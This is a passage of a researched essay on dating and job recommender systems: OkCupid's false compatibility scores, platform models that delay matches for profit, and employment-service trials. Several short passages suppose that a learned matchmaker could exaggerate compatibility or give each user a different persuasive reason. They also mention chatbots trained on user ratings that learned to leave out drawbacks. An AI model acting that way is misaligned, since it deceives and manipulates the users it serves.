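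OkCupid showed the false score to both members of a pair. Ines might have replied more often because she also saw the 90% score, or because Leo expected to get on with her and so wrote a better message. Showing the false score to only one of them would have separated these explanations.

### The correction and the missing numbers

After the experiment, OkCupid told users their correct scores. In a radio interview, *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), Rudder said that this notice went to every user who had sent a message under a test score. If so, someone who saw a false 30% and never wrote to a good match would not have heard that the score was false.

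The correction could have been the most informative part of the experiment, because if pairs kept talking after learning that they were a 30% match, their interest no longer depended on the score. Rudder does not report whether they did. He does describe a similar reversal in January 2013, when OkCupid hid all photographs for seven hours. When the photos came back, 2,200 people were in conversations that had started while the photos were hidden, and those conversations "melted away". Users care more about photographs than about a percentage, but the episode suggests that early interest may not last once people learn more about each other.

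Rudder published no sample sizes or error bars. His only hint of the sample size is in an interview, WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*, where he mentions about 500 people who sent messages and later got the notice. If each group in the table had 500 first messages, the rise from 10% to 17% would be 3.3 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce, but the fall from 20% to 16% would be only 1.6 times its standard error. If the 500 were spread over the six false combinations of true and displayed scores, each group would have about 83, and even the rise would be 1.3 times its standard error.

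Four messages are also a poor measure of liking. Rudder says that exchanges of contact details followed the same pattern, though the data were noisier. One user commented under his post that she had sat through two-hour dates with boring people because the site rated them above 90% and she hoped things would improve. She was trusting the score, but the site would have counted her polite messages as a success.

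### Telling people who likes them

Other experiments gave users true information. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2016 trial on a dating platform that normally charged users to see who had liked them. The platform gave a random half of 100,000 new users this feature free for a month. The researchers analyzed about 15,800 heterosexual users of the mobile app. The table gives averages per user for that month, counting only contact with people who had already liked that user.

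| | Men without the feature | Men with it | Women without the feature | Women with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First messages sent | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Conversations of four or more messages | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

*So, Who Likes You?* (Bapna, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the same trial and found that the feature increased matches by 14.4% for women and 11.5% for men.

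In both groups, about a third of first messages led to a conversation. The feature made people write more often but, unlike OkCupid's false scores, didn't make each message more successful, possibly because only the sender had new information, whereas both people saw the score at OkCupid. The comparison is rough, because users with the feature also wrote to people they would otherwise have thought out of reach.

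Their matches also had a wider average age gap, 4.5 years rather than 4.1, and 61% were between people of different races, up from 57%. Yoo and colleagues explain these differences without assuming that users' tastes broadened. Liking a stranger risks rejection, so people hold back from those they want but don't expect to get, and the feature removes some of that risk. In their simulations, the feature matched users with partners who ranked slightly higher by the users' own estimated preferences. But their model assumes that those preferences are fixed, so it couldn't have detected reshaping. The feature's effect on liking was no longer significant after the first week, and its effect on messages weakened.

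In *Your Preference or Mine?*, Shi and Zhang (2019) tested predictions of what the other side wants. They added daily lists of 100 recommended people to a dating site and randomly assigned 10,755 users to four versions.

- "People you might prefer" used the profiles of people the user had visited or written to.
- "People who might prefer you" used the profiles of people who had visited or written to the user.
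- A third list combined the two by using the profiles of people with whom the user had exchanged visits and messages.
- The control group saw popular users in random order under the title "System Recommendation".

All three personalized lists led users to write more messages than the control list did. But among users who had sent the same number of messages, "People who might prefer you" increased matches more than twice as much as "People you might prefer". On the study's logarithmic scale, the gains were 0.019 versus 0.008 for men, and 0.014 versus 0.006 for women.

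Users who were shown who might prefer them also wrote to less sought-after people on the list. The site's search tool, which showed no such predictions, offers a check on whether these users had lowered their standards. When users found people through search, the people they wrote to were equally sought-after in every group. Their choices changed only where the site displayed the prediction, as one would expect if it steered them without changing their tastes. This is better evidence than OkCupid offers, though it covers only a week. The list's title and the people on it also changed together, so Shi and Zhang cannot say how much of the effect came from the title.

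### A compatibility badge in the laboratory

A controlled experiment can keep the candidates the same and change only the label. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021), participants first took a fake personality test. They all received the same vague report, which was meant to make them trust the algorithm, and most found it fairly accurate. Participants then rated how willing they would be to message each of eight invented dating candidates, based only on photographs.

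One group saw a "+90% compatibility" badge on four of the eight faces. Another group saw no badges but had already seen four of the faces five times, for one second each time, among other photographs. The table shows how much each treatment raised willingness to write, in standard deviations.

| | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility badge | 0.24 (*p* = 0.083) | 0.21 (*p* = 0.097) |
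| Face seen five times before | 0.24 (*p* = 0.003) | 0.41 (*p* < 0.001) |

Agudo and Matute conclude that people resist open advice about dating, such as a badge, but respond to hidden influence, such as seeing a face repeatedly. The same kind of badge did make participants more willing to vote for invented politicians. The evidence for resistance in dating, which seems to count against OkCupid's result, is weak. In Experiment 3, the badge and the repeated faces had effects of the same size. The badge's effects were 2.7 and 2.8 times their standard errors, which would normally count as significant. The published *p*-values are higher, apparently because they were adjusted for the number of comparisons. A small effect of the badge, in the same direction as OkCupid's, fits the data better than no effect.

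Showing a face repeatedly is closer to reshaping preferences, because seeing it again gives no information about whether the person would make a good partner. The matchmaker in the four-person market also changed preferences by showing people to each other. But participants gave their ratings in the same session, so the effect may be short-lived. The candidates were also invented, so they could not refuse anyone.

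### How a score can make itself true

On a real platform, a score can affect a match at several points. Suppose Leo writes Ines a thoughtful message 20% of the time if he sees a compatibility score of 30%, and 60% of the time if he sees 90%. Otherwise he writes a perfunctory one. She replies to 30% of thoughtful messages and 10% of perfunctory ones. The higher score raises her reply rate from 14% to 22%, even if she never sees it. If she also sees it, and it makes her 1.5 times as likely to answer either kind of message, the rate rises to 33%.

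Leo's interest may affect how much she likes him. PJ Vogt, a host of the WNYC Studios program, told Rudder about a laboratory finding by the psychologist Arthur Aron. As Vogt described it, strangers were much more likely to fall for each other if told, truly or not, that the other person was attracted to them.

OkCupid calculated its match percentage by applying a formula to users' answers, so the extra conversations did not automatically affect it. A learned matchmaker could use them as evidence. Suppose it shows a 90% match to any kind of pair if it predicts that more than 15% of their first messages will lead to a conversation, and 30% to all others. Two kinds of pair, X and Y, are equally well suited. Both respond like OkCupid's bad matches, so 17% of first messages lead to a conversation if they see 90%, and 10% do if they see 30%. The matchmaker's first estimates for X and Y differ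 slightly by chance.

| Kind of pair | First estimate | Score shown | Conversation rate that month | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 16% | 90% | 17% | 17% |
| Y | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The gap between the estimates has grown from 2 points to 7, although the pairs do not differ. X will keep its high score and Y its low one. If the operator checks the new estimates against next month's conversations, the two will match almost exactly, and more data of this kind will make the operator more confident in the wrong estimates.

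The error persists because the display has only two levels. Suppose the matchmaker instead shows its estimate directly, and the conversation rate is 8% plus half the number shown. X, shown 16%, stays at 16%, while Y, shown 14%, rises to 15%, then 15.5%, halving the gap each month until it also reaches 16%. The forecast is then accurate and treats the two kinds of pair alike, but half of the 16% exists only because users see the forecast.

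An operator can detect both problems by showing random scores to a small share of pairs, as OkCupid did, and comparing pairs that saw the same score. X and Y would then have the same conversation rate. The operator could avoid lying by hiding the score from those pairs instead.

A matchmaker rewarded for conversations has a reason to exaggerate compatibility, since at OkCupid's rates a false 90% score immediately gets more conversations from bad matches. It may lose conversations later, when disappointing dates teach users to ignore the score. A longer horizon could therefore restrain the matchmaker here, unlike in the four-person market.

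Besides changing beliefs, the loop can narrow what people try. In *Constructing intimacy in algorithm mediated online dating*, a Chinese user says that after he liked one person, the app showed him mostly people of the same type. He later liked different types on purpose to see whether the recommendations would change. A user who never tests the app this way may mistake its prediction for his own settled taste.

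### AI matchmakers that give reasons

Some matchmaking services in 2026 offer reasons for a match instead of a score. Known, an AI dating app, interviews users by voice for about 15 minutes about their upbringing, past relationships and what they are looking for. According to the South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026), the app then proposes a match with a written summary of why the two might be compatible, and charges US$15 to meet. One San Francisco user waited weeks for a match, read the summary and decided the person was not her type.

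Grindr's chief executive told Marketplace that the company's AI tier, Edge, works "like a concierge". Hinge uses AI at a later step, to suggest ways to start a conversation. These suggestions could make Leo's first message more thoughtful, whatever he believes about Ines, and so make her more likely to reply.

Neither Marketplace nor the South China Morning Post reports any data on whether these features lead to more or better dates. It's unclear how well OkCupid's experiment predicts their effects. A written reason might persuade people more than a number like 90% does, or it might give them something specific to disagree with.

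A written summary also lets the matchmaker give each person a different reason for the same match. It could stress Leo's steadiness to Ines and her sense of adventure to Leo, influencing both sides at once, as the matchmaker in the four-person market had to. If an operator trained the model that writes the summaries on which ones people accepted, it could learn to do this without being told to, much as the chatbots trained on users' ratings learned to leave out drawbacks.

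An operator could measure the effect by proposing the same kinds of match, randomly including a summary with some of them, and recording who agreed to meet.

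## Dating platforms that earn more when users keep searching

Many dating platforms sell monthly subscriptions or show advertisements, so they stop earning from a user who finds a partner and leaves. Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, models which recommendations would be most profitable for such a platform. If it cannot charge high fees, it often earns the most by introducing people who will turn each other down. Users' tastes never change in the model, so the extra profit comes entirely from steering whom they meet. Other economists have found conditions under which this incentive disappears, and there is little public evidence on whether any app acts on it.

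### How long a user holds out

In Gieselmann's model, a monopoly platform serves two sides, such as men and women. Everyone agrees on who is desirable, and the platform knows how desirable each user is. In each period, a user pays a fee or sees advertisements, then meets one person from the other side. If both accept, they leave as a couple; otherwise, both can search again.

Each partner in a match gets a value equal to the product of the two partners' desirability. Suppose popular users have a desirability of 2 and ordinary users 1. A match is then worth 4 to each partner if both are popular, 2 if only one is, and 1 if neither is.

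A popular woman who meets an ordinary man must decide whether to accept 2 now or keep looking. Suppose she holds out for a popular partner, whom she meets with probability *φ* in each period, and searching costs her *s* per period. The value of continuing is

*V* = (1 − *δ*)(4*φ* − *s*) / (*δ* + (1 − *δ*)*φ*)

Here *δ* is the chance that she drops out in any period, perhaps because she has met someone elsewhere. If nobody drops out, this simplifies to 4 − *s*/*φ*, because she searches for 1/*φ* periods on average and pays *s* each time. She turns the ordinary man down if *V* is at least 2.

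The platform can therefore keep her searching by making popular partners rare, but if they are too rare, she will settle for an ordinary one. If the fee is 0.4, she must meet a popular man at least one time in five to keep searching. An ordinary user whom popular users always reject must meet another ordinary user at least two times in five, or joining isn't worth the fees.

### Why waiting can replace a personal price

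An earlier draft, Gieselmann's *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (2024), has an example that fits these values once rescaled. In each period, 3 popular and 8 ordinary users join each side. Nobody drops out, everyone pays 0.4 per period, and the platform sets the meeting rates at the minimums above. Popular users turn down every ordinary user they meet.

Popular users then search for 5 periods on average and ordinary users for 2.5. The market is in a steady state when each side has 15 popular users (3 × 5) and 20 ordinary ones (8 × 2.5). In each period, 3 of the popular users and 8 of the ordinary ones find partners and leave, and the same numbers arrive. Meetings also balance, because 12 popular users on each side meet 12 ordinary users on the other. The 35 users on each side pay 14 in total.

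The table compares this with other policies the platform could choose. Revenue is per period, for one side of the market.

| Who meets whom | Fee per period | Average periods of search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals, with personal fees | 4 if popular, 1 if ordinary | 1 | 20 |
| Equals, with one fee | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Popular users only | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Mostly unequals, with one low fee | 0.4 | 5 if popular, 2.5 if ordinary | 14 |
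| Every popular user with an ordinary one | 1.375 | 1 | 15.1 |

If the platform can set a different fee for each user, it earns the most by pairing equals immediately and charging them the full value of the match. With a single fee, it can't charge popular users more without losing the ordinary ones. Delaying matches solves this problem because popular users are willing to wait longer, so they end up paying 2 each, while ordinary users pay 1. If the fee can't go above 1, this policy earns 14, more than any other.

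If the platform can charge a higher single fee, it earns even more by pairing all the popular users with ordinary ones. Joining is then worth 1.375 on average to an ordinary user, so the platform can charge everyone that much. Users don't have to wait, but they are matched with different people. The platform's pricing therefore affects whether the harm in Gieselmann's model is delay or mismatched couples.

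Under the low-fee policy, everyone ends up with an equal, so the final matching is stable. Gieselmann notes that Hinge claims to use the Gale–Shapley algorithm. Even if every couple Hinge produced were part of a stable matching, Hinge could still have introduced them later than necessary.

### Advertisements and overconfident users

Advertising gives the platform another reason to spread payments over several visits, because doubling the number of advertisements in a visit usually less than doubles the revenue. In the 2024 example, the platform does best with a moderate number, which earns 3.68 per unit of annoyance to users. With the same recommendations as before, it earns about 51 per period, compared with 20 from personal fees.

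Much of that gain comes from the assumption that advertisements are lucrative, but delay is also profitable in itself. If the platform paired equals immediately and showed them all the advertisements they would tolerate in one visit, it would earn only about 32. Better targeting strengthens the case for advertising because it raises revenue without annoying users more. In this example, advertising with delay is more profitable than personal fees once advertising earns more than 1.43 per unit of annoyance.

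Users who overrate themselves can be more profitable still. Suppose some ordinary users believe they are popular and never learn otherwise, and one user in twenty drops out each period. The overconfident users accept only popular partners, who reject them, so they keep searching until they drop out.

To exploit this, the platform charges popular users about 1.89 per period instead of 4 and introduces them to each other immediately. At the lower price, a popular user would rather wait than accept an ordinary partner, so the overconfident users think they should wait too. Each overconfident user pays about 36 on average and never finds a match. The platform gives up about 6 per period on the three popular newcomers and gains about 32 from each overconfident one. The scheme becomes profitable once about 2% of ordinary newcomers are overconfident, according to Gieselmann's formula.

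Gieselmann cites evidence that unemployed people overestimate how quickly they will find work and revise their expectations too little. In the model, however, overconfident users learn nothing from rejections, no matter how many they get. If they lowered their standards after a few, each would pay much less and the platform would need more overconfident users.

### Higher standards without a change of taste

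Popular users in the model are choosy because waiting is cheap and eventually gets them a popular partner. If the fee doubled to 0.8 and the meeting rates stayed the same, they would accept ordinary partners at once. By changing the terms on which they search, the platform changes their standards, meaning the least they will accept, without changing how they rank partners.

A popular user values a popular partner by 2 more than an ordinary one, so she won't pay more than 2 to wait. This limits what the platform can earn from this steering. If the platform could also reshape her tastes, it could raise the limit.

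Suppose popular users come to value ordinary partners less, so a mixed match is worth only 1.5 to them. They will now pay up to 2.5 to avoid one. If the fee still can't go above 1, the platform does best by lowering it to 0.1 and making meetings between equals rarer. Popular users then search for 25 periods on average and ordinary users for 10, and revenue rises from 14 to 15.5. The platform doesn't need to change ordinary users' tastes, because either user can prevent a match by refusing it.

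Changing users' tastes hurts popular users in a way that steering alone does not. Before the change, a popular user got a payoff of 2 after fees, the same as if she had accepted the first person she met. After it, her payoff is 1.5 by her original tastes, although accepting the first person would have given her almost 2. With her original tastes, she could always protect herself by settling early, but she no longer wants to once they have changed.

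A learned matchmaker could discover the steering policy with a short planning horizon, because a user who rejects someone today pays again in the next period. It might steer users too much at first, because it would need a longer horizon to account for the ordinary users who leave when they meet too few people who will accept them. Discovering the reshaping policy would also require a longer horizon if tastes change slowly. Gieselmann's platform doesn't have to learn, because it is given everyone's type and calculates the best rule.

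### Why better matching sometimes pays

Wittbrodt (2025), in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The platform in this model can't see who is desirable, so it lets users choose among plans with different prices and mixes of partners. As long as ordinary users are willing to match with each other, the platform earns most when everyone meets only people as desirable as they are. This holds even when users pay only while they are searching.

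This is because popular users gain the most from meeting popular partners. In the example above, replacing an ordinary partner with a popular one is worth 2 to a popular user but only 1 to an ordinary user. Adding popular partners to the cheap plan therefore tempts popular users to switch to it, and the platform must cut the price of the expensive plan to keep them. It also makes the expensive plan worse, because popular users then spend some of their meetings with ordinary users instead of with each other.

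Wittbrodt's platform may still treat ordinary users badly. It can refuse to serve them, and if it controls how often people meet, it may slow down meetings on the cheap plan to make the expensive one more attractive. Mixing ordinary and popular users can also become profitable if ordinary users start rejecting each other in the hope of meeting someone popular.

Gieselmann also finds that pairing equals is best when the platform can charge different users different fees, with no upper limit. The two models' conclusions therefore differ largely because of their assumptions about what platforms can charge. Gieselmann points out that dating platforms typically charge everyone on the same tier the same price, and that Apple caps in-app purchases at $999.99, while traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times that.

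*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) examines which technologies a dating platform would invest in. In the model, users differ in taste but not in desirability, so each person suits some partners better than others. Couples leave the platform as soon as they meet and gradually learn how well they suit each other. If they are disappointed, they separate, and each can pay to return.

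If a fraction *γ* of couples stay together, the average user returns 1/*γ* − 1 times, paying a fee each time. When *γ* is 50%, that averages one payment per user. If better predictions raise *γ* to 80%, the average falls to 0.25 payments. Antler and colleagues prove that better information about compatibility reduces the platform's profit even after it adjusts its fee. In their model, as on many apps, newcomers join free, so the platform can't charge them at the start for the better predictions.

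Faster introductions have the opposite effect. When meeting someone new is easy, people leave mediocre partners sooner, so *γ* falls and more of them return. The platform therefore has a reason to speed up introductions, but not to improve its predictions or even to use all the information it already has. As in Gieselmann's model, users become choosier although their tastes stay the same. Antler and colleagues find that faster introductions still benefit both the platform and its users, because patient users also pay lower fees.

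### Popular people at the top of the list

A recommender has a popularity bias if it shows already popular users more often than others. *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* examines this bias in theory and with data. Gieselmann's platform has this bias when it chooses whom ordinary users meet. In the low-fee example, popular people make up 43% of users, but ordinary users meet them 60% of the time.

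Popularity bias alone doesn't show that an operator is trying to delay matches. A system that predicts whom a user will like favors people whom many users like, as CoupLink's old ranking did. To identify deliberate delay, an outsider would also need to know how likely the popular people were to like the user back. A recommender that maximizes matches leaves out popular people who would probably reject the user, whereas Gieselmann's platform includes them for that reason.

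Experimental evidence from the job market shows that selling attention can reduce matches. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) reports an experiment with 465,000 employers on a large online job platform. Advertisements moved workers with premium memberships to the top of employers' search results. Those workers got more attention from employers, but overall hiring fell by 0.9%. Dating apps that sell extra visibility could have the same problem. Fewer matches would then be a side effect of selling visibility, rather than the result of an operator choosing bad matches to prolong the search.

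### What could hold a platform back

Users who can easily switch to a competitor have less reason to tolerate delay. Gieselmann defends the assumption of a single platform by noting that Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and other popular services, and that in a recent study users treated Tinder and its rival Bumble as almost independent products. Gieselmann and Rasch (2021), in *Dating Platforms*, model competition between companies that use fake profiles to attract naive users. Competition protects users when everyone uses only one platform, but fake profiles can raise the companies' profits when people on one side use several.

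A platform might also care about its reputation. The 2024 draft allows for this by adding the value of the couples formed to the platform's objective. In the low-fee example, this would discourage only the policy that creates mixed couples. It would not discourage delay, because delay produces the same couples as pairing equals immediately. Delay would hurt the platform's reputation if some users dropped out before finding anyone, or if users complained about how long their search took.

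Word of mouth could be more effective. In the example, the platform earns 14 by delaying matches and 11 by pairing equals for a fee of 1. If quick matches led satisfied couples to bring in 27% more newcomers, in the same proportions, the platform would earn the same either way. That isn't implausible, though neither of Gieselmann's papers estimates the effect. Kishimoto and colleagues' findings suggest that delay could also discourage users and drive them away. Gieselmann's model leaves this out, because its dropout rate doesn't depend on how a user's search is going.

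If each user paid a single upfront fee for the whole search, the operator would gain nothing by extending it to a second period. In the example, it would also earn 20 instead of 14, provided it could charge popular users 4. According to Gieselmann, platforms don't do this because people are reluctant to pay a large sum online, advertisements can earn more, and overconfident users pay more in installments. The AI dating app Known instead charges for each meeting, which removes its incentive to encourage idle browsing, but it still earns more if the first date fails.

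### Allegations and evidence about real apps

In February 2024, plaintiffs sued Match Group in a federal court in California (*Oksayan v. Match Group*). According to Gieselmann, the complaint alleges that the company tries to monopolize users' attention, and that its push notifications "prey on users' fear of missing out" on possible matches. The quoted allegation supports the assumption that attention is valuable to the company, but it isn't evidence of deliberate mismatching, because notifications could keep people on an app even if it recommended the best partners it could find.

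Studies of couples don't settle the matter. Gieselmann cites a 2010 study that found online matches were approximately efficient and stable, but its data predate the large dating apps. A 2024 study found that people who had met their spouses online were less satisfied with their marriages. The apps' recommendations could be the reason, but it could as easily be who uses the apps or how people behave when they have many alternatives.

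The operator's own records would be better evidence. For each recommendation, a regulator could compare the predicted chance of a match with the chances for other people the app could have shown. An app that regularly passed over better prospects might have a good reason, such as to avoid showing the same people to too many users or, like Rios and colleagues' algorithm, to save a likely match for later. To distinguish these reasons from delaying matches for profit, an operator could randomly assign some cities to a version that maximizes lasting matches, then compare them with the other cities on how long people search, how many find partners and how much they pay.

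## Job recommendations to applicants and employers

Unlike a dating platform that charges by the month, a public employment service has no reason to keep people searching. In randomized trials run by several such services, job recommendations changed where people applied and had small effects on hiring. These effects seem to come mostly from new information. But when applicants crowd into the same jobs, even a well-meaning service can gain by changing which jobs they want.

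### Showing job seekers more options

In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019) invited 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. Everyone used an ordinary search page for the first three weeks. Half could then switch to a page that asked for their preferred occupation and suggested related ones. One list gave the occupations that people in that occupation most often move into, and another gave those that need similar skills. Maps showed where job seekers faced the least competition.

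The suggestions broadened the range of occupations people looked at by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as three months of unemployment does on its own. Interviews rose by 44%, mainly among people who had been searching narrowly, especially those out of work for more than 80 days. The trial showed no sign that more people found jobs, but it was too small to detect a realistic increase.

In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) used a far larger sample. They built a recommender for Platsbanken, the Swedish employment service's job board, which carries almost every advertised vacancy in the country. The system describes each user and each vacancy with 128 numbers, which it refits every day to the past 30 days of clicks. It then recommends vacancies that similar users have viewed.

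The researchers randomized both sides of the market. Half of 1.9 million users saw recommendations, and half of 605,000 vacancies could appear in them. The system also made lists for the other users but didn't display them, so the researchers could see what people would have clicked on anyway. Users who saw their lists clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often and on other vacancies 1% less often. Their employment over the next six months was about 0.7% higher. Recommending a vacancy raised a user's chance of working at that workplace by 10%, although Le Barbanchon and colleagues give 5% in another summary of the trial.

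### Better information or different aims

In Edinburgh, job seekers who had already been searching broadly narrowed their search when they received occupation suggestions. Suggestions that only made people want more variety would not have had this effect. Belot and colleagues attribute it to learning. They suggest that someone who finds many occupations about equally attractive may conclude that the unlisted ones suit her less.

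Learning could also explain why the suggestions helped people who had been out of work for longer. Suppose a bookkeeper values a bookkeeping job at 10 and a payroll job at 9. When she loses her job, she thinks 10% of her bookkeeping applications would succeed. After reading the page, she thinks 7% of payroll applications would. Bookkeeping still looks better, with an expected value of 1.0 per application against 0.63. After three months of rejections, she lowers her estimate for bookkeeping to 6%, and payroll looks slightly better, at 0.63 against 0.6. She applies for payroll jobs even though she would still rather be a bookkeeper.

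Much of the increase in interviews came from searches that participants made outside the computer room, so the suggestions changed more than the options on one screen. Participants most likely learned that they could do other kinds of work. But a new liking for that work would have had the same effect, and the trial's data cannot separate the two explanations because participants were not asked to rank jobs that they were equally likely to get.

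The Swedish results could also be explained by recommendations informing people about vacancies. Recommendations had larger effects on hiring when the vacancy was less popular, or further from the user's home or usual occupation, and people are more likely to miss such vacancies on their own. The data could support a sharper test of whether seeing warehouse jobs gives people a taste for warehouse work. If it does, they should also click more on warehouse vacancies that the system never recommended. The 1% fall in clicks on other vacancies doesn't settle this, because it averages over similar and dissimilar jobs. A rise in clicks on similar jobs would show that the recommendations had done more than point out particular vacancies, though it could reflect a new belief about warehouse work rather than a new taste for it.

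### Why crowding makes tastes worth changing

Suppose four applicants can each apply for one of four jobs, A, B, C and D. Each applicant has a 50% chance of being suitable for any given job, and each employer hires one of its suitable applicants at random, if it has any.

| Applicants for A, B, C, D | Expected hires | Average chance of a job |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.94 | 23% |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 38% |
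| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.75 | 44% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 50% |

When all four apply for A, at least three must fail. This crowding is called congestion. Moving one of them to B lowers expected hires at A by only 0.06, because A still has three applicants, and raises expected hires at B by 0.5.

Now suppose every applicant values job A at 10 and every other job at 6. The service can relieve some of the congestion just by telling everyone how many people have applied for each job. An applicant who knows that three others have applied for A expects 10 × 0.23 = 2.3 from joining them and 6 × 0.5 = 3 from applying for B, so B is the better choice. With this information, two applicants will settle on A, one on B and one on C.

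Giving applicants more information will not get anyone to apply for D, because even with two applicants, A offers each a 37.5% chance and an expected value of 3.75, compared with 3 for D. An operator that counts hires would gain another 0.25 expected hires if one of them applied for D instead. It could hide A from that person or make her like A less. If she came to value A at less than 8, she would choose D herself.

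Her move would raise the expected value of the other applicant for A from 3.75 to 5 but lower her own, judged by her original tastes, from 3.75 to 3. Total value would rise from 13.5 to 14, so an operator could defend the change as good for applicants overall. Such a change raises the objective whenever people's tastes are more alike than the jobs available. The operator needs to change preferences on only one side, because the employer at D would already hire her if she were suitable.

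### How far steering can spread applicants out

A service that controls the recommendations can relieve congestion without changing anyone's tastes. The Swedish system left out vacancies that had received more than 200 clicks in the past month. If the extra applications it generated had succeeded at the usual rate, they would have raised hiring in recommended jobs by 3.1%. Their lower success rate reduced that gain by about 1 percentage point, while competition between applicants reduced it by only about 0.05 of a point.

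Congestion might be worse if everyone used such a system. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial of occupational advice in which many other job seekers lost out once most people in a local market received the advice.

Behaghel and colleagues took congestion into account when choosing which firms to recommend to job seekers. In late 2019 they emailed links to firms to about 530,000 French job seekers, and compared them with about 270,000 who got no email. The firms came from La Bonne Boîte, a website where the French employment service lists employers that seem likely to hire soon based on its data, whether or not they have advertised.

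To choose the firms, the researchers built a model of each local market with three features:

- Some firms are likely to hire more people than others.
- Applicants are less likely to apply, and firms less likely to hire them, if the job is far from their usual occupation.
- Each additional application to a firm adds less to its expected hires.

The researchers calculated the probability of recommending each firm to each person that would maximize total expected employment, then used those probabilities to select the firms in each person's emails at random. An applicant might therefore see a firm in a neighboring occupation because the best firms in her own already had enough applicants.

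A recommendation raised the person's chance of getting a job at that firm by 18%. The effect on overall employment was small. The share of people who found short-term work within four months rose by 0.14 percentage points, or about 1% (*p* = 0.09), and the share who found any job did not detectably change.

The model recommended firms that were more likely to hire the job seekers, but they applied to few of them. About one in 143 applications to recommended firms led to a job, compared with an estimated one in 386 if people had applied across all the firms on the website. Job seekers applied to only 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, and Behaghel and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 6.2% without the emails. They suggest repeating the emails or involving caseworkers.

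In the four-job example, an operator that could assign people to jobs would not need to change their tastes. The French service could only make suggestions, and it missed most of its potential gain because people did not act on them. Such an operator gains more from influencing applicants than from improving its list of suggestions. The French model could not learn this, because it treated applicants' reluctance to change occupation as fixed and did not update on their responses.

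Employers were also reluctant to hire people from other occupations. Applications in a person's own occupation were 1.5 times as likely to succeed as those in more distant ones. An operator that persuaded people to change occupation would therefore gain more if it also persuaded employers to hire them.

### Measuring welfare by applications

An employment service could aim for applicants' welfare instead of hires. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, derive a score for doing so. Let *a* be the chance that a person applies for a vacancy when she sees it, and *p* the chance that she gets the job if she applies. Up to a constant, the value of showing her the vacancy is

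*p* × [−ln(1 − *a*)]

The part in brackets rises faster than *a* itself. Someone who would almost always apply for a job probably stands to gain a lot from it, whereas a job she would rarely apply for is usually barely worth the effort.

| Vacancy | Chance she applies | Chance of success if she applies | Expected hires | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to get | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.067 |
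| More attractive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.092 |

A system that counts hires would treat these two vacancies as equally good, but the welfare score favors the more attractive one.

Bied and colleagues ran two experiments with the French employment service. The first compared an existing system based on people's stated search criteria, a system that predicted hires, and combinations of the two. Job seekers responded better to the combinations. The second experiment added a system based on predicted applications and one that approximated the welfare score. Both new systems did much better than the original ones, particularly on clicks and applications. The researchers estimated that the system approximating the welfare score came close to the best possible ranking, and that the application-based system was only slightly behind.

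The score measures welfare only if the system has not influenced people's tastes. Suppose a service made the first vacancy seem more appealing, doubling her chance of applying to 0.4. Expected hires would double, but the welfare score would rise by a factor of 2.3, because a higher chance of applying counts as evidence that the job is worth more to her. An operator that maximized this score could therefore gain more from reshaping her preferences than one that maximized hires. Calculating the score from her earlier chance of applying would avoid this, but would ignore anything useful she had learned since.

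### Whether recruiters' criteria move

Recommendations to employers can help them hire. In Horton's 2017 experiment, employers on Upwork, an online freelance market, received recommendations of workers. Le Barbanchon and colleagues say this made recruitment easier, and Behaghel and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such services can raise the share of vacancies filled. The simpler explanation for a higher share is that employers spent less time searching for people they already wanted, but they could instead have become willing to hire different people.

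In Sweden, recommending a vacancy increased applications to it by 2% but did not detectably increase hiring. Having more applicants does not necessarily make employers less selective.

AI can also change what recruiters know about each applicant. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever of the two they chose. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardized test.

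AI interviews increased job offers by 12%. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), 18% more applicants also started work and 17% more were still employed after 30 days. The last two figures imply that those who started work were almost as likely to stay for a month as before. This makes it less likely that recruiters made more offers by lowering their standards. In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI agents as a way of collecting information. If the AI drew better answers from applicants, recruiters could have made more offers without changing their criteria.

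In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) show how much recruiters' criteria might have to change for them to agree with an AI. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score the same 1,019 interviews. Compared with shortlists based on the recruiters' scores, those based on the AI's scores had a share of women over 10 percentage points higher and a share of people from underrepresented racial minorities over 7 points higher. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good at predicting applicants' careers a year later.

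A recruiter who came to agree with the AI might therefore be correcting a mistake. The experiment could not test whether seeing the AI's scores would change recruiters' minds, because the recruiters and the AI scored applicants independently. But it found that recruiters tended to score later answers much as they had scored the first, so a score shown before the interview could plausibly influence them. If the operator then trained the AI on their decisions, its scores could become self-fulfilling, like compatibility scores on a dating app.

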